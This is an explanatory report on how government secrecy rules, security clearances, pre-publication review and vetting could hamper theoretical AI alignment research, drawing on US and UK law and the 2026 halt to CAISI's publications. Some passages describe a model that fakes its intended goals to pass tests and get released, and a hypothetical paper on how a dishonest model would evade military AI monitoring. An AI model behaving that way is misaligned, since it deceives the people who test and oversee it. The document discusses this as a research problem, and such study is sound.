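# Secrecy, security clearances and government employment as obstacles to theoretical AI alignment research

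## Why might government work be a problem for alignment theorists?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Since 2023, several writers and one advisory body to the US Congress have proposed that a government run the development of advanced AI, or the alignment research that should accompany it, as a national programme. One objection is that government work often comes with secrecy rules, background checks, fixed pay scales and limits on publication. These conditions might cut alignment theorists off from the open discussion where they develop much of their thinking, and put off the few people best able to do the work.

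### What alignment theorists do

Governments and researchers define the field similarly. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2026) described alignment as steering advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviour. How to do this for systems more intelligent than humans is an open research problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warned that researchers may not solve it before such systems arrive, which many experts expect within a few years.

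Much alignment research is experimental. A team trains a model, changes something and measures what happens. Conceptual (or theoretical) work consists mainly of defining problems, building mathematical models and finding counterexamples, with few or no large experiments. The essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* raises one such conceptual question: what if a system that behaves well is only pretending to have the goals its makers wanted?

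Suppose developers run ten thousand tests and the system passes them all. It may have the intended goals, or it may have different goals, recognise that it is being tested, and behave well so that its developers will release it. Both explanations predict the same results, so more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them. A theorist would try to define "having a goal" precisely enough to identify a difference between the honest system and the pretending one besides their behaviour under test, and would then propose a way to check for it. Colleagues would try to describe a system that passes the check and still pretends, which they can do without a data centre. If they succeed, the proposal fails.

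The same essay distinguishes the pretending system from others that are easy to confuse with it. One has the right goals only until its circumstances change, for instance because those goals rest on a belief that later turns out false. Another has goals built on concepts that differ slightly from its makers'. Conceptual work typically produces such distinctions. The field needs them because no known law connects how developers train a large neural network with the goals, if any, that it ends up with, whereas physics lets an engineer calculate a rocket's path from its design.

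Much of this proposing and refuting happens on the Alignment Forum, a public website where researchers post drafts and criticise each other's ideas. It opened in 2018 and is run by the team behind LessWrong, a broader discussion site. The Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* explains that all its posts and comments are automatically copied to LessWrong. In just under three years, several hundred researchers contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments to the Forum.

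Anyone can read the Forum, but few people can post on it freely. According to the site's 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review. Working on alignment professionally was not enough for membership; several existing members usually had to be excited about a candidate's work first. Non-members could submit a piece and wait a few days for a decision, or post on LessWrong and hope a member would promote it. An idea was suitable for the Forum if its author would raise it with a colleague in the lab or with someone at a research workshop, so many half-finished ideas qualified that no journal would publish.

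The membership figure is five years old and counts people with posting rights, not theorists, but it suggests how small the core of the discussion was. One reason is that newcomers have no accepted method to learn and apply. The guide calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning roughly that its researchers do not yet agree on what the problem is or what would count as a solution, and it started beginners on four separate introductions covering several schools of thought. Adding researchers may not speed up the work much either. *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, an essay that imagines a well-funded emergency alignment project started late, expresses doubt that even 40 motivated and well-funded top AI scientists could solve the problem in a few years, because conceptual progress is hard to divide among many people working at once. This is one writer's judgement, not a measurement, and the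 essay allows that things may look different nearer the end. If it is right, a government could not make up for lacking a few good theorists by hiring a hundred ordinary ones.

### Proposals for state-run programmes

Some of the proposals put safety first. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, would have the government compel the leading AI companies to cooperate on safety and alignment research, overseen by officials from the Energy Department or another civilian agency. The companies would carry out their riskiest training runs in government-owned data centres disconnected from outside networks. The government would either give independent groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center a large say in the research priorities or recruit them to run the project.

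The best-known proposal, which has a different aim, comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners approved the report, and this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which puts an order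 at the front of a supplier's queue.

The recommendation does not mention alignment, secrecy or staff vetting, but secrecy might be expected because of the role it gives the secretary of defense and because its model is the Manhattan Project, the classified wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. A 2025 reply in Lawfare, an online publication on national-security law, pointed out that the Manhattan Project was not the only precedent. The Apollo programme cost about the same share of national output, roughly 0.4 percent a year, and involved society much more widely. A programme could therefore be enormous without being secret, although a commission that wanted to win a race with China might not choose the Apollo model.

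Other writers treat secrecy as likely or necessary. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location by some point between late 2026 and 2028. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* quotes and disputes that forecast, but treats his premises about investment and military importance as believable. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists and make the security case at length in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which was published with passages redacted. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and they want any national project to have security "baked in from the ground up".

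Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but her plan for such a project shows where theorists might work. Its safety and alignment team is divided into smaller teams, one for each research agenda, which meet regularly to compare results, so theorists could discuss their work with each other. The plan's summary of safety features includes dissent channels, whistleblower protection and a board of technical experts, all of which help concerns reach the project's leaders. But a theorist with a faulty proof mostly needs critics to find the error, and those critics may well be outside the project.

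### Three settings for a theorist in government

Working conditions in government vary widely, and those in classified programmes are the strictest. When a government classifies information, only authorised people may see it, and there are penalties for disclosing it. To see it, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. Even people with a clearance may see only what their particular task requires, a rule called need-to-know or compartmentalisation. A theorist in such a programme might not be allowed to read the work of the team next door.

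Unclassified government institutes restrict researchers less than classified work does. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has employed alignment theorists. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department. Staff at such institutes are public servants, so they may face vetting, official pay scales and pre-publication review, which requires them to submit their writing to an agency for approval before it is published. They can still make most of their work public.

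Governments can also give grants to outsiders, who keep their university posts and ordinary salaries. UK AISI's Alignment Project made its first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects in 8 countries, from a fund of more than £27 million that included £5.6 million from OpenAI. But grants can stop. In February, AISI promised a second round that summer, but the fund's page, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, later listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI still expects to run other academic grants.

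Military-funded research need not be secret. *AI Forge* (2026) announced a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed with the National Science Foundation, in close collaboration with CAISI, to fund university-led research teams. Officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped to choose the 15 research challenges, and a non-profit was to run the forum that manages the projects. The challenges concern interpretability (making a model's workings understandable to people), control and resistance to attack, so a theorist of the kind described above would fit only some of them. The announcement gives no terms on publication, which would determine how open the work is.

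Researchers can be bound by government secrecy without being government employees. Under the contracts the Commission recommended, a researcher could stay on a company's payroll, at the company's rate rather than a civil servant's, and still do classified work under the secrecy of a weapons programme.

### The objection as an argument

A government theory team is a group doing conceptual alignment work as employees or contractors of a state. The objection to setting one up rests on four premises:

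1. The team would work under secrecy rules.
2. Those rules would stop two-way exchange with outsiders.
3. Conceptual progress depends on that exchange.
4. Vetting, pay and publication limits would keep away the few people who matter.

If all four are true, the team would achieve little, however large its budget.

The case for secrecy is less obvious for theory than for software. A spy who steals a trained model has a working system, whereas a definition of deception is no use as a weapon. The reason to classify theory is that some findings may be dual-use, meaning they help make AI safer but also help someone build more capable or more dangerous AI. An account of how training produces goals might be one. By contrast, *Training AGI in Secret* argues that publishing the arguments for a system's safety would not help a rival go faster, and that Chinese intelligence would probably learn most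 of the secrets anyway. Officials may still prefer to classify results first and decide later which are harmless.

A theorist with a clearance can still read public websites, but the exchange she needs is two-way. She may not be free to post a half-formed idea and ask what is wrong with it, or to correct an outsider's mistake when the answer is secret. Critics also cannot find flaws in an argument they have never seen. *Training AGI in Secret* predicts that a secret AGI project would leave a few dozen people to judge whether its systems are aligned, and that the White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one could leak information. Its proposals include giving at least ten thousand external researchers heavily monitored access to the newest internal models. That would matter most to experimenters, since a theorist working on definitions needs readers more than she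 needs the latest model.

That essay also expects private companies to be secretive. It guesses that the public will learn of a company's new capability three to nine months after the company has it, and it expects companies to separate their teams further as security tightens. This matters for the secrecy premise because a theorist who turns down a government post may go to a company with a confidentiality agreement. In that case, the field loses only what the government's rules would have restricted beyond the company's.

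The Forum's founders thought that better communication would help an immature field, and they built a website on that belief. Their belief is a reason to take seriously the premise that progress depends on open exchange, but it doesn't prove it. The doubt about whether conceptual work can be divided among many people could even count against the premise. If a few people make most of the advances, the same people might do nearly as well working together in secret.

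The recruitment premise concerns whether the right people would join. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a secret project might interview recruits' friends and relatives, perhaps give recruits a polygraph test, and then monitor them continually. By some counts, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, and the article suggests that investigators might be unable to complete checks on a large fraction of the people such a project wanted. The count covers AI researchers in general and determines origin by where they took their first degree. Alignment theorists are a much smaller group and may have a different mix of nationalities. The premise also assumes that the important people are few and hard to replace. Someone could reject that assumption and still accept the claims about polygraphs and pay.

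Three of the four premises, secrecy, the loss of exchange and the need for exchange, form a single argument about isolation, which fails if any one of them is false. If secrecy rules still let theorists discuss their drafts with outsiders, the rules are only a nuisance. If theory progresses well enough without outside exchange, isolation does little harm. The recruitment premise is independent of the other three. A team with complete freedom to publish would still fail if nobody good applied, and a brilliantly staffed team could still go wrong for lack of critics. The two problems also need different remedies, since higher salaries do not reduce isolation and a generous publication policy does not help a candidate who fails a background check.

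Whether the premises hold also depends on the setting. A classified programme is secret by definition and has the heaviest vetting. An unclassified institute may keep only a few projects secret, but the pay problem remains. Most of the objection doesn't apply to a university grant unless the contract restricts publication, though the funding may not last. A single programme could also combine settings. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed making some government data centres top secret and using the rest mainly for interpretability research, with facilities for outside scientists to study large models. A theorist in the open part could debate ideas with anyone in the field, unless the argument depended on a result from the secret part.

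## What could a government stop its alignment theorists from publishing?

A government can keep its researchers' work from the public in three ways. It can classify the information, enforce agreements people signed to get a clearance, or tell its staff not to publish. An instruction to staff has the least legal backing, and the US government gave one to its own AI testing unit in 2026.

Suppose a government theorist has finished a forty-page draft. The main part contains a new definition of a system that pretends to share its makers' goals, and a counterexample that refutes an older definition. A later chapter shows how the order of a model's training data affects the goals it ends up with. A developer could use the same equations to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. An appendix applies the theory to software that the armed forces use to monitor their own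 AI systems, and explains how a dishonest model would get past it. She wants to post the whole draft on the Alignment Forum and see what people find wrong with it.

### Who may classify the draft, and on what grounds

American officials classify information mainly under a presidential order rather than an act of Congress. The current order, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), appears to still be in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* treats it as the basis of much current policy. In August 2026, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* called for rolling back over-classification, which concerns how officials apply the existing rules.

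An official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions all hold:

1. The official has "original classification authority". The president, the vice-president, and the agency heads and officials whom the president designates have it, and they can delegate it in writing.
2. The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone produce it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight subject categories.
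4. The official concludes that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage also sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

Under the order's condition about ownership, an official may classify the training result if a government employee derives it at work, because the government has then produced it. No official can use the order to classify the same result if an independent researcher works it out and posts it on the Forum, however much it might help a rival.

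Two of the eight categories could cover alignment theory. One is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the other is vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, projects and plans that relate to national security. The rest concern subjects such as weapons, intelligence sources, foreign relations and nuclear safeguards. Officials could easily connect AI with national security, since the White House strategy lists AI and autonomy among its priorities for battlefield dominance and describes AGI as a possible source of fundamentally new threats. For most alignment papers, the hard question is whether an official could describe the damage from disclosure.

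Few pieces of alignment research would be harder to justify classifying than the draft's definition and its counterexample. A foreign laboratory that read them would learn that one way of recognising an honest system doesn't work, which might make its own systems safer. Officials are also barred from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security", and they must not classify anything if they have significant doubt about the need to.

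The clause on basic research might not protect a theorist, though, because an official who believes that the United States is in a race to AGI could regard all alignment theory as clearly related to national security. The theorist would then have to rely on the requirement to describe the damage. The rule about doubt wouldn't help her in court either, because under the order it creates no rights that a judge can review.

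An official could more easily describe the damage from disclosing the training result, which would let a rival get the same model for a third of the computing cost. The result also helps developers give a system the goals they intend, but the four conditions don't require officials to weigh that benefit against the harm. A later part of the order does let officials declassify information in exceptional cases, when the public interest outweighs the need for protection. The result is clearly dual-use, and the theorist and the official could disagree about it in good faith. They would be less likely to disagree about the appendix, which describes a vulnerability in a military system.

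An agency must mark which portions of a draft are secret, and if they make up only a small part of it, the agency should move them to a classified addendum whenever practicable. The theorist might then post the definition while the rest stays classified. But if her reason for trusting the new definition is the training result, Forum readers would get a conclusion without its proof and couldn't do the checking she wanted from them. Officials can also classify a compilation of harmless items if together they reveal something new that meets the standard.

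In a large programme, agencies would usually make this decision in advance rather than paper by paper, by writing classification guides that set out what kinds of information are secret. An employee who repeats or summarises such information carries its markings forward, and needs no classification authority of her own to do so. If a guide listed methods that make training cheaper, the theorist would have to mark her own chapter. The guide's writers would have had to guess at results nobody had found yet, and if they were cautious, the guide could cover a great deal. If the guide didn't settle the matter and she believed a result needed classifying, she would have to protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which would have 30 days to decide. Contractors and grant-holders have the same duty.

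Classification normally has an end date. If the official classifying the information can't set an earlier one, the default is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. If systems more intelligent than humans arrive within ten years, a safety argument classified for the default period could still be secret when they do. Information stays classified even if someone leaks it.

Anyone with authorised access to classified information can challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel, and then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. The Obama administration's order protects challengers from retribution. It also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. That ban could matter to a theorist who had shown that a government AI system was unsafe. But the finding would also describe a vulnerability,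 which would give an embarrassed official a lawful ground for classifying it.

### Fundamental research at universities

University theorists with federal funding have stronger protection. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that Soviet-bloc intelligence was collecting research from universities and federal laboratories. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that open scientific communication had contributed little. That debate led to the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189.

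Under NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification, and it must decide whether to do so before it awards the grant or contract. It must also review its awards periodically, so a project that starts open is not guaranteed to stay open. Agencies may not otherwise restrict how researchers carry out or report unclassified fundamental research, except where a statute allows it.

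The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. Conceptual alignment work fits well at present, because researchers post so much of it. But the definition is somewhat circular. If a programme planned from the start to keep its theory in-house, its managers could argue that its results aren't of the kind people ordinarily publish. The policy also applies to "colleges, universities, and laboratories", so a theory team in a department's head office would have a weaker claim to its protection than one at a national laboratory.

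*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary, welcomed NSDD-189 but criticized a loophole in it and in the accompanying memorandum to cabinet officers. The exception for statutes certainly leaves room for export-control law, under which telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) interprets NSDD-189 as meant to keep fundamental research free of that restriction. The exemption depends on openness, so a university that accepted a contract letting an agency block publication might lose it, and might then have to check the nationality of everyone in a seminar before the theorist could present her training result there.

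A president could withdraw NSDD-189 with a signature, but it has lasted four decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that the directive's principles still largely govern federal research policy. It also cited a 2024 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government. That report judged the principles still valid even though, as in AI, commercial innovation now matters more to military performance and academic research has moved closer to commercial use.

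Newer research-security rules have focused on researchers rather than their results. Agencies require researchers to disclose certain outside relationships and bar them from joining some foreign talent programmes. The White House's 2026 strategy would add automated vetting of funding proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. A university theorist might have to report much more about herself but still be free to publish her work.

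### The nuclear exception

American law treats one kind of information as secret without any official having to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created this category, called Restricted Data, and the 1954 Act that replaced it kept a revised version. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Information in the category stays secret until the government removes it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, on the government's reading, it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the state.

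In 1979 the government used the Act to get an injunction stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

The Act would cover an alignment paper only if the paper contained nuclear data. A test of whether a model can help design a bomb might contain such data, but pure theory would not. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research born secret. If it did, independent researchers could no longer avoid secrecy by refusing government jobs, and much of the difference between publishing from inside and outside government would disappear.

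### The British rules

Britain has no close equivalent of the American order. The government's classification policy sorts official information into three tiers, Official, Secret and Top Secret, and the person who creates a document normally chooses the tier. Official covers most of what civil servants write, so a theory paper from a UK AISI employee would probably start as Official. The tier determines how staff should handle a document, but doesn't by itself make disclosure a crime.

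Criminal liability comes mainly from the Official Secrets Act 1989 and depends on the subject of the disclosure and, for most people, on whether it is damaging. Civil servants and government contractors commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure about security and intelligence, defence or international relations without authority. Defence includes research on the armed forces' equipment, so posting the appendix about military monitoring software would risk prosecution. The Act also covers information whose disclosure is likely to result in a crime, which could include instructions for turning a commercial model into a tool for cyberattacks. These offences carry a maximum sentence of two years in prison, and the Act has no public-interest defence.

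The definition of deception fits under none of these headings. The training result is harder to place than it would be in America, because the Act has no general category for science related to national security. A British department could keep that result secret more easily through its authority over staff than through the criminal law.

### What a theorist promises when she gets a clearance

Before an American can see classified information, she must be cleared, have a need to know and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The standard form, SF 312, forbids her to disclose classified information without authorisation and requires her to ask an official first if she is unsure whether something is classified. These obligations have no end date, but the form doesn't require her to submit everything she writes for review.

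People who handle "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence material that the government keeps under separate access controls, sign a stricter agreement. They must submit any writing, including fiction, for review before showing it to anyone without access if it contains such material, describes the activities behind it or may derive from it. The CIA and some other agencies have broader review rules, which still apply to people after they leave.

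The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, wrote a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam. When he joined in 1968, he had signed an agreement not to publish any information relating to the agency without its approval, but he didn't submit the manuscript. An encyclopedia entry, *Snepp v. United States*, describes the book's contents as unclassified. The Court still held that he had breached a fiduciary obligation (a duty of loyalty like a trustee's) and that the government was entitled to the book's proceeds. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Snepp v. United States*, the decision established that such agreements don't violate employees' right to free speech.

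A theorist could therefore break the rules by publishing a harmless text without submitting it for review. If she did alignment research at an intelligence agency under an agreement like Snepp's, she would probably have to submit her definition of deception even though nobody could properly classify it. Few theorists earn much in royalties for the government to seize, but she could also lose her clearance, and with it her job.

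Five former government employees challenged pre-publication review in *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used vague standards, took too long and gave officials too much discretion. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled against them, finding the agencies' rules reasonable under *Snepp*, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A theorist who found the review intolerable would have to persuade the agency or Congress to change it.

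A government theorist's draft could wait weeks or months for prepublication review. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit held that the CIA should take no more than 30 days over a review. Under the agreement for compartmented information, the government promises an answer within 30 working days. Reviews can take much longer in practice, and some of the *Edgar* plaintiffs complained of waiting many months for decisions on their books. Forty pages of mathematics might clear review faster than a memoir if the agency had a reviewer who could follow them. Otherwise the reviewer would have to find someone who could, quite possibly one of the author's colleagues.

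A comment on the Forum would count as publication for these purposes. Under the agreement for compartmented information, the duty applies whenever a theorist wants to show covered writing to someone without access, whether in a book, a two-line reply or an email to a friend at a university. A six-week wait may not matter much for a journal article, which can spend longer in peer review, but it would make an online argument almost impossible. If a theorist and a critic exchange five replies each, and each of hers waits 30 working days, the exchange takes about seven months, and the critic will probably have lost interest.

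A government alignment theorist could still discuss public problems unrelated to her secret work, at least under the narrower agreements. But she would have to judge which problems were unrelated, and she would risk her career if she judged wrongly. The Obama administration's procedure for challenging a classification doesn't cover documents that employees must submit for pre-publication review.

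In Britain, the strictest duty of secrecy applies to members of the intelligence agencies and to anyone a minister places under the same rule by formal notice. They commit an offence if they disclose, without authority, any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their position, even if the disclosure does no damage. The duty continues after they leave.

The everyday constraint on other civil servants is the Civil Service Code, which forbids them to disclose official information without authority. This duty also continues after they leave. The code for managing civil servants requires them to get their department's approval before making public statements that might disclose official information or draw on official experience. A Forum comment about one's own government research would need this approval. Neither code sets a deadline like the American 30 days,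 but managers can approve a whole class of work in advance. A British team could therefore post quite freely if its department wanted it to, and UK AISI has published much of its research.

### When the government simply tells its staff to stop

As their employer, the government could stop alignment theorists from publishing even if all their work was unclassified and they had never signed a clearance agreement. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. The Court left open whether academic scholarship and teaching should be treated differently, and it is unclear how much that would help a theorist in a government department.

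CAISI's recent history shows how such an instruction can work. The centre tests AI models, often before companies release them, and until mid-2026 it published assessments of their capabilities and relative performance. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release. The order's text, reproduced in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), stresses collaboration with industry.

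But part of the testing would be secret. Several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The NSA would decide which models were capable enough to come under the framework. The agencies had to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, among others.

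Within about a week, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. White House officials had also told it to remove a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

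The motive for the halt is uncertain. Some officials saw it as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. They were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve the centre's power. The story contains no allegation that a published assessment had done harm.

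In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two sources saying the centre's testing and research continued as before. The centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on OpenAI's models and is well known for conceptual research. So the restriction applied to an organisation that employed at least one prominent alignment theorist, although the reports concern the centre's assessments, not his theoretical work.

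The instruction was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI's public reports didn't resume. That month Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) later reported.

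Five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration on 3 August, but their letter concerned the government's unpredictable limits on access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The AI testing framework stayed secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement in September with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, but then declined to produce key documents.

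By 8 November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent director. The Associated Press (AP) reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. A pause tied to one executive order had lasted five months by then.

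CAISI's assessments were evaluations that compared particular models, some of which could carry out cyberattacks, and the new order had just made the measurement of cyber capability a classified process. Officials could reasonably worry that a public score would reveal part of what the secret benchmark was meant to protect. A bad result could also affect a company's plans to release a model. A theory paper giving a definition of deception, with a counterexample, would raise none of these concerns, so the reported reason for the halt would not apply to it.

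The Wall Street Journal reported a halt to model assessments in June, but in November the Associated Press wrote more broadly that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That may be shorthand for the same thing. If it was meant literally, the restriction had spread, and a theorist at the centre couldn't have counted on an exemption.

The lack of procedure in the CAISI halt would carry over to theory more readily than the reason for it. To classify a paper, an official needs the proper authority, a subject category, a describable harm and an end date, and the author can contest the decision. Reports of the CAISI halt mention an instruction from officials but none of these safeguards. The order on classification forbids officials to classify information that needs no protection in order to delay its release, but that rule doesn't cover an ordinary instruction to staff. In this one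 respect, a theorist doing unclassified work has weaker safeguards for a particular paper than a colleague with a clearance. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that needed executive discretion and secrecy. An official who took that view could easily extend it from evaluations to theory.

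A government theorist might find it easier to invoke NSDD-189 than CAISI's evaluators would have, because her work is closer to fundamental research than testing commercial products is. The directive forbids restricting such research except by classifying it. She would first have to show that her office counts as a laboratory, and then find someone with the power to overrule the instruction not to publish, since the directive contains no appeal procedure. A university team with a federal grant would be in a much better position. Officials couldn't properly tell it to withhold an unclassified theorem, though they might decide not to renew the grant.

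An American theorist who had never held a clearance could probably also resign and write up her definition again, since federal law gives the government no copyright in its employees' official work. A British theorist who resigned would still have a duty not to disclose official information without authority, so she would need her old department's permission or a good argument that the idea was never official information.

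## Who could get a clearance, and how long would it take?

An American security clearance usually takes three to eight months, and non-citizens are almost always ineligible. Britain puts more weight on how long a candidate has lived in the country.

### How the American process works

A candidate for an American clearance needs an employer to sponsor her, either a federal agency that has offered her a job or a contractor whose work involves classified information. The contractor also needs a clearance of its own. The National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a government office or an already cleared contractor must nominate the company and show that a specific contract requires the clearance. Investigators then examine the company's owners and investors. A small alignment non-profit would have to find such a sponsor before its staff could see anything classified.

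Contractors can't get people cleared just in case. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, quotes a regulation that limits them to the minimum number of clearance requests they need and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees".

The candidate then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, finances, criminal record and drug use. Most questions reach back seven or ten years. A simpler form is slowly replacing it. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that agencies collected only a few hundred of the new forms between April and June 2026. Investigators sent back 2.9 percent of all submissions in that quarter because of mistakes such as missing fingerprints, and each rejection caused an average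 delay of 12.5 days.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most investigations. DCSA (2025) says it is responsible for 85 percent of federal clearance decisions. Its investigators check records and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the candidate. A former intelligence official in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* warns students to expect the CIA's process, which includes a polygraph, to be "uniquely intimidating, intrusive and exhausting".

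Officials called adjudicators then decide whether to grant the clearance. They apply thirteen guidelines from a 2017 directive known as SEAD 4, which cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- personal conduct, sexual behaviour, criminal conduct and finances;
- alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions;
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities.

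Each guideline lists facts that cause concern and facts that reduce it. Adjudicators are supposed to consider the whole person, but they must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, which means against the candidate. If they deny her a clearance, she gets written reasons and can appeal within the government. Courts will rarely reconsider the decision itself, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance.

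If early checks find nothing worrying, the government can grant temporary access, often called an interim clearance, while the investigation continues. Jones writes that contractors' staff can get it only if they are citizens, and normally for no more than one year. Any evidence of adverse information rules a candidate out, and the government can withdraw temporary access without appeal. Temporary access doesn't normally cover nuclear Restricted Data, so it might be of limited use to a theorist at a weapons laboratory.

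The government continues to vet employees after it clears them. Agencies used to reinvestigate people every few years, but they now run automated record checks continuously. DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. A cleared employee must report certain changes in her life, in addition to any duty to submit her writing for review. She needs advance approval for most private foreign travel, and she must report continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection or personal obligation, including online ones.

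Casual public contact is exempt from these reporting duties. A theorist who answered a stranger in Berlin on the Alignment Forum would probably have nothing to report, but she would probably have to report the relationship if they became close friends while writing papers together for two years. The requirement shouldn't stop her from collaborating with foreigners, but it might make her more careful about whom she befriends.

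### How long it takes

The council's main figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA's newer figures for defence contractors' staff, reported by ClearanceJobs, include every case, which is partly why they look worse.

| What the figure measures | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90 percent, January–March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Whole process, defence contractors, all cases, mid-2026 | 243 days | 197 days |
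| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work, April–June 2026 | 24 days | 11 days |

The government-wide figures and the preliminary decisions are for "High Risk" cases, which include Top Secret, and "Moderate Risk" cases, which include Secret. The council's targets for the whole process are 75 days for High Risk cases and 40 days for Moderate Risk cases.

The government-wide figures may be less reliable than they look. They are identical to projections the council had published three months earlier. In October to December 2025, the last quarter for which Jones could find actual data, the averages were 205 and 92 days. If the newer figures are right, Top Secret clearances became much faster in a single quarter. GAO, Congress's auditor, has also found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. Jones reports that 36 of the 42 statistics GAO sampled,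 all from one quarter of 2024, were wrong, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Agencies told GAO that they had corrected the calculation for later data.

For contractors, an average Top Secret case spent 20 days on initial paperwork, 97 on the investigation and 126 waiting for adjudication. A theorist with relatives in several countries would give both investigators and adjudicators more to check, so her case might well be among the slowest 10%, which the government-wide figures omit.

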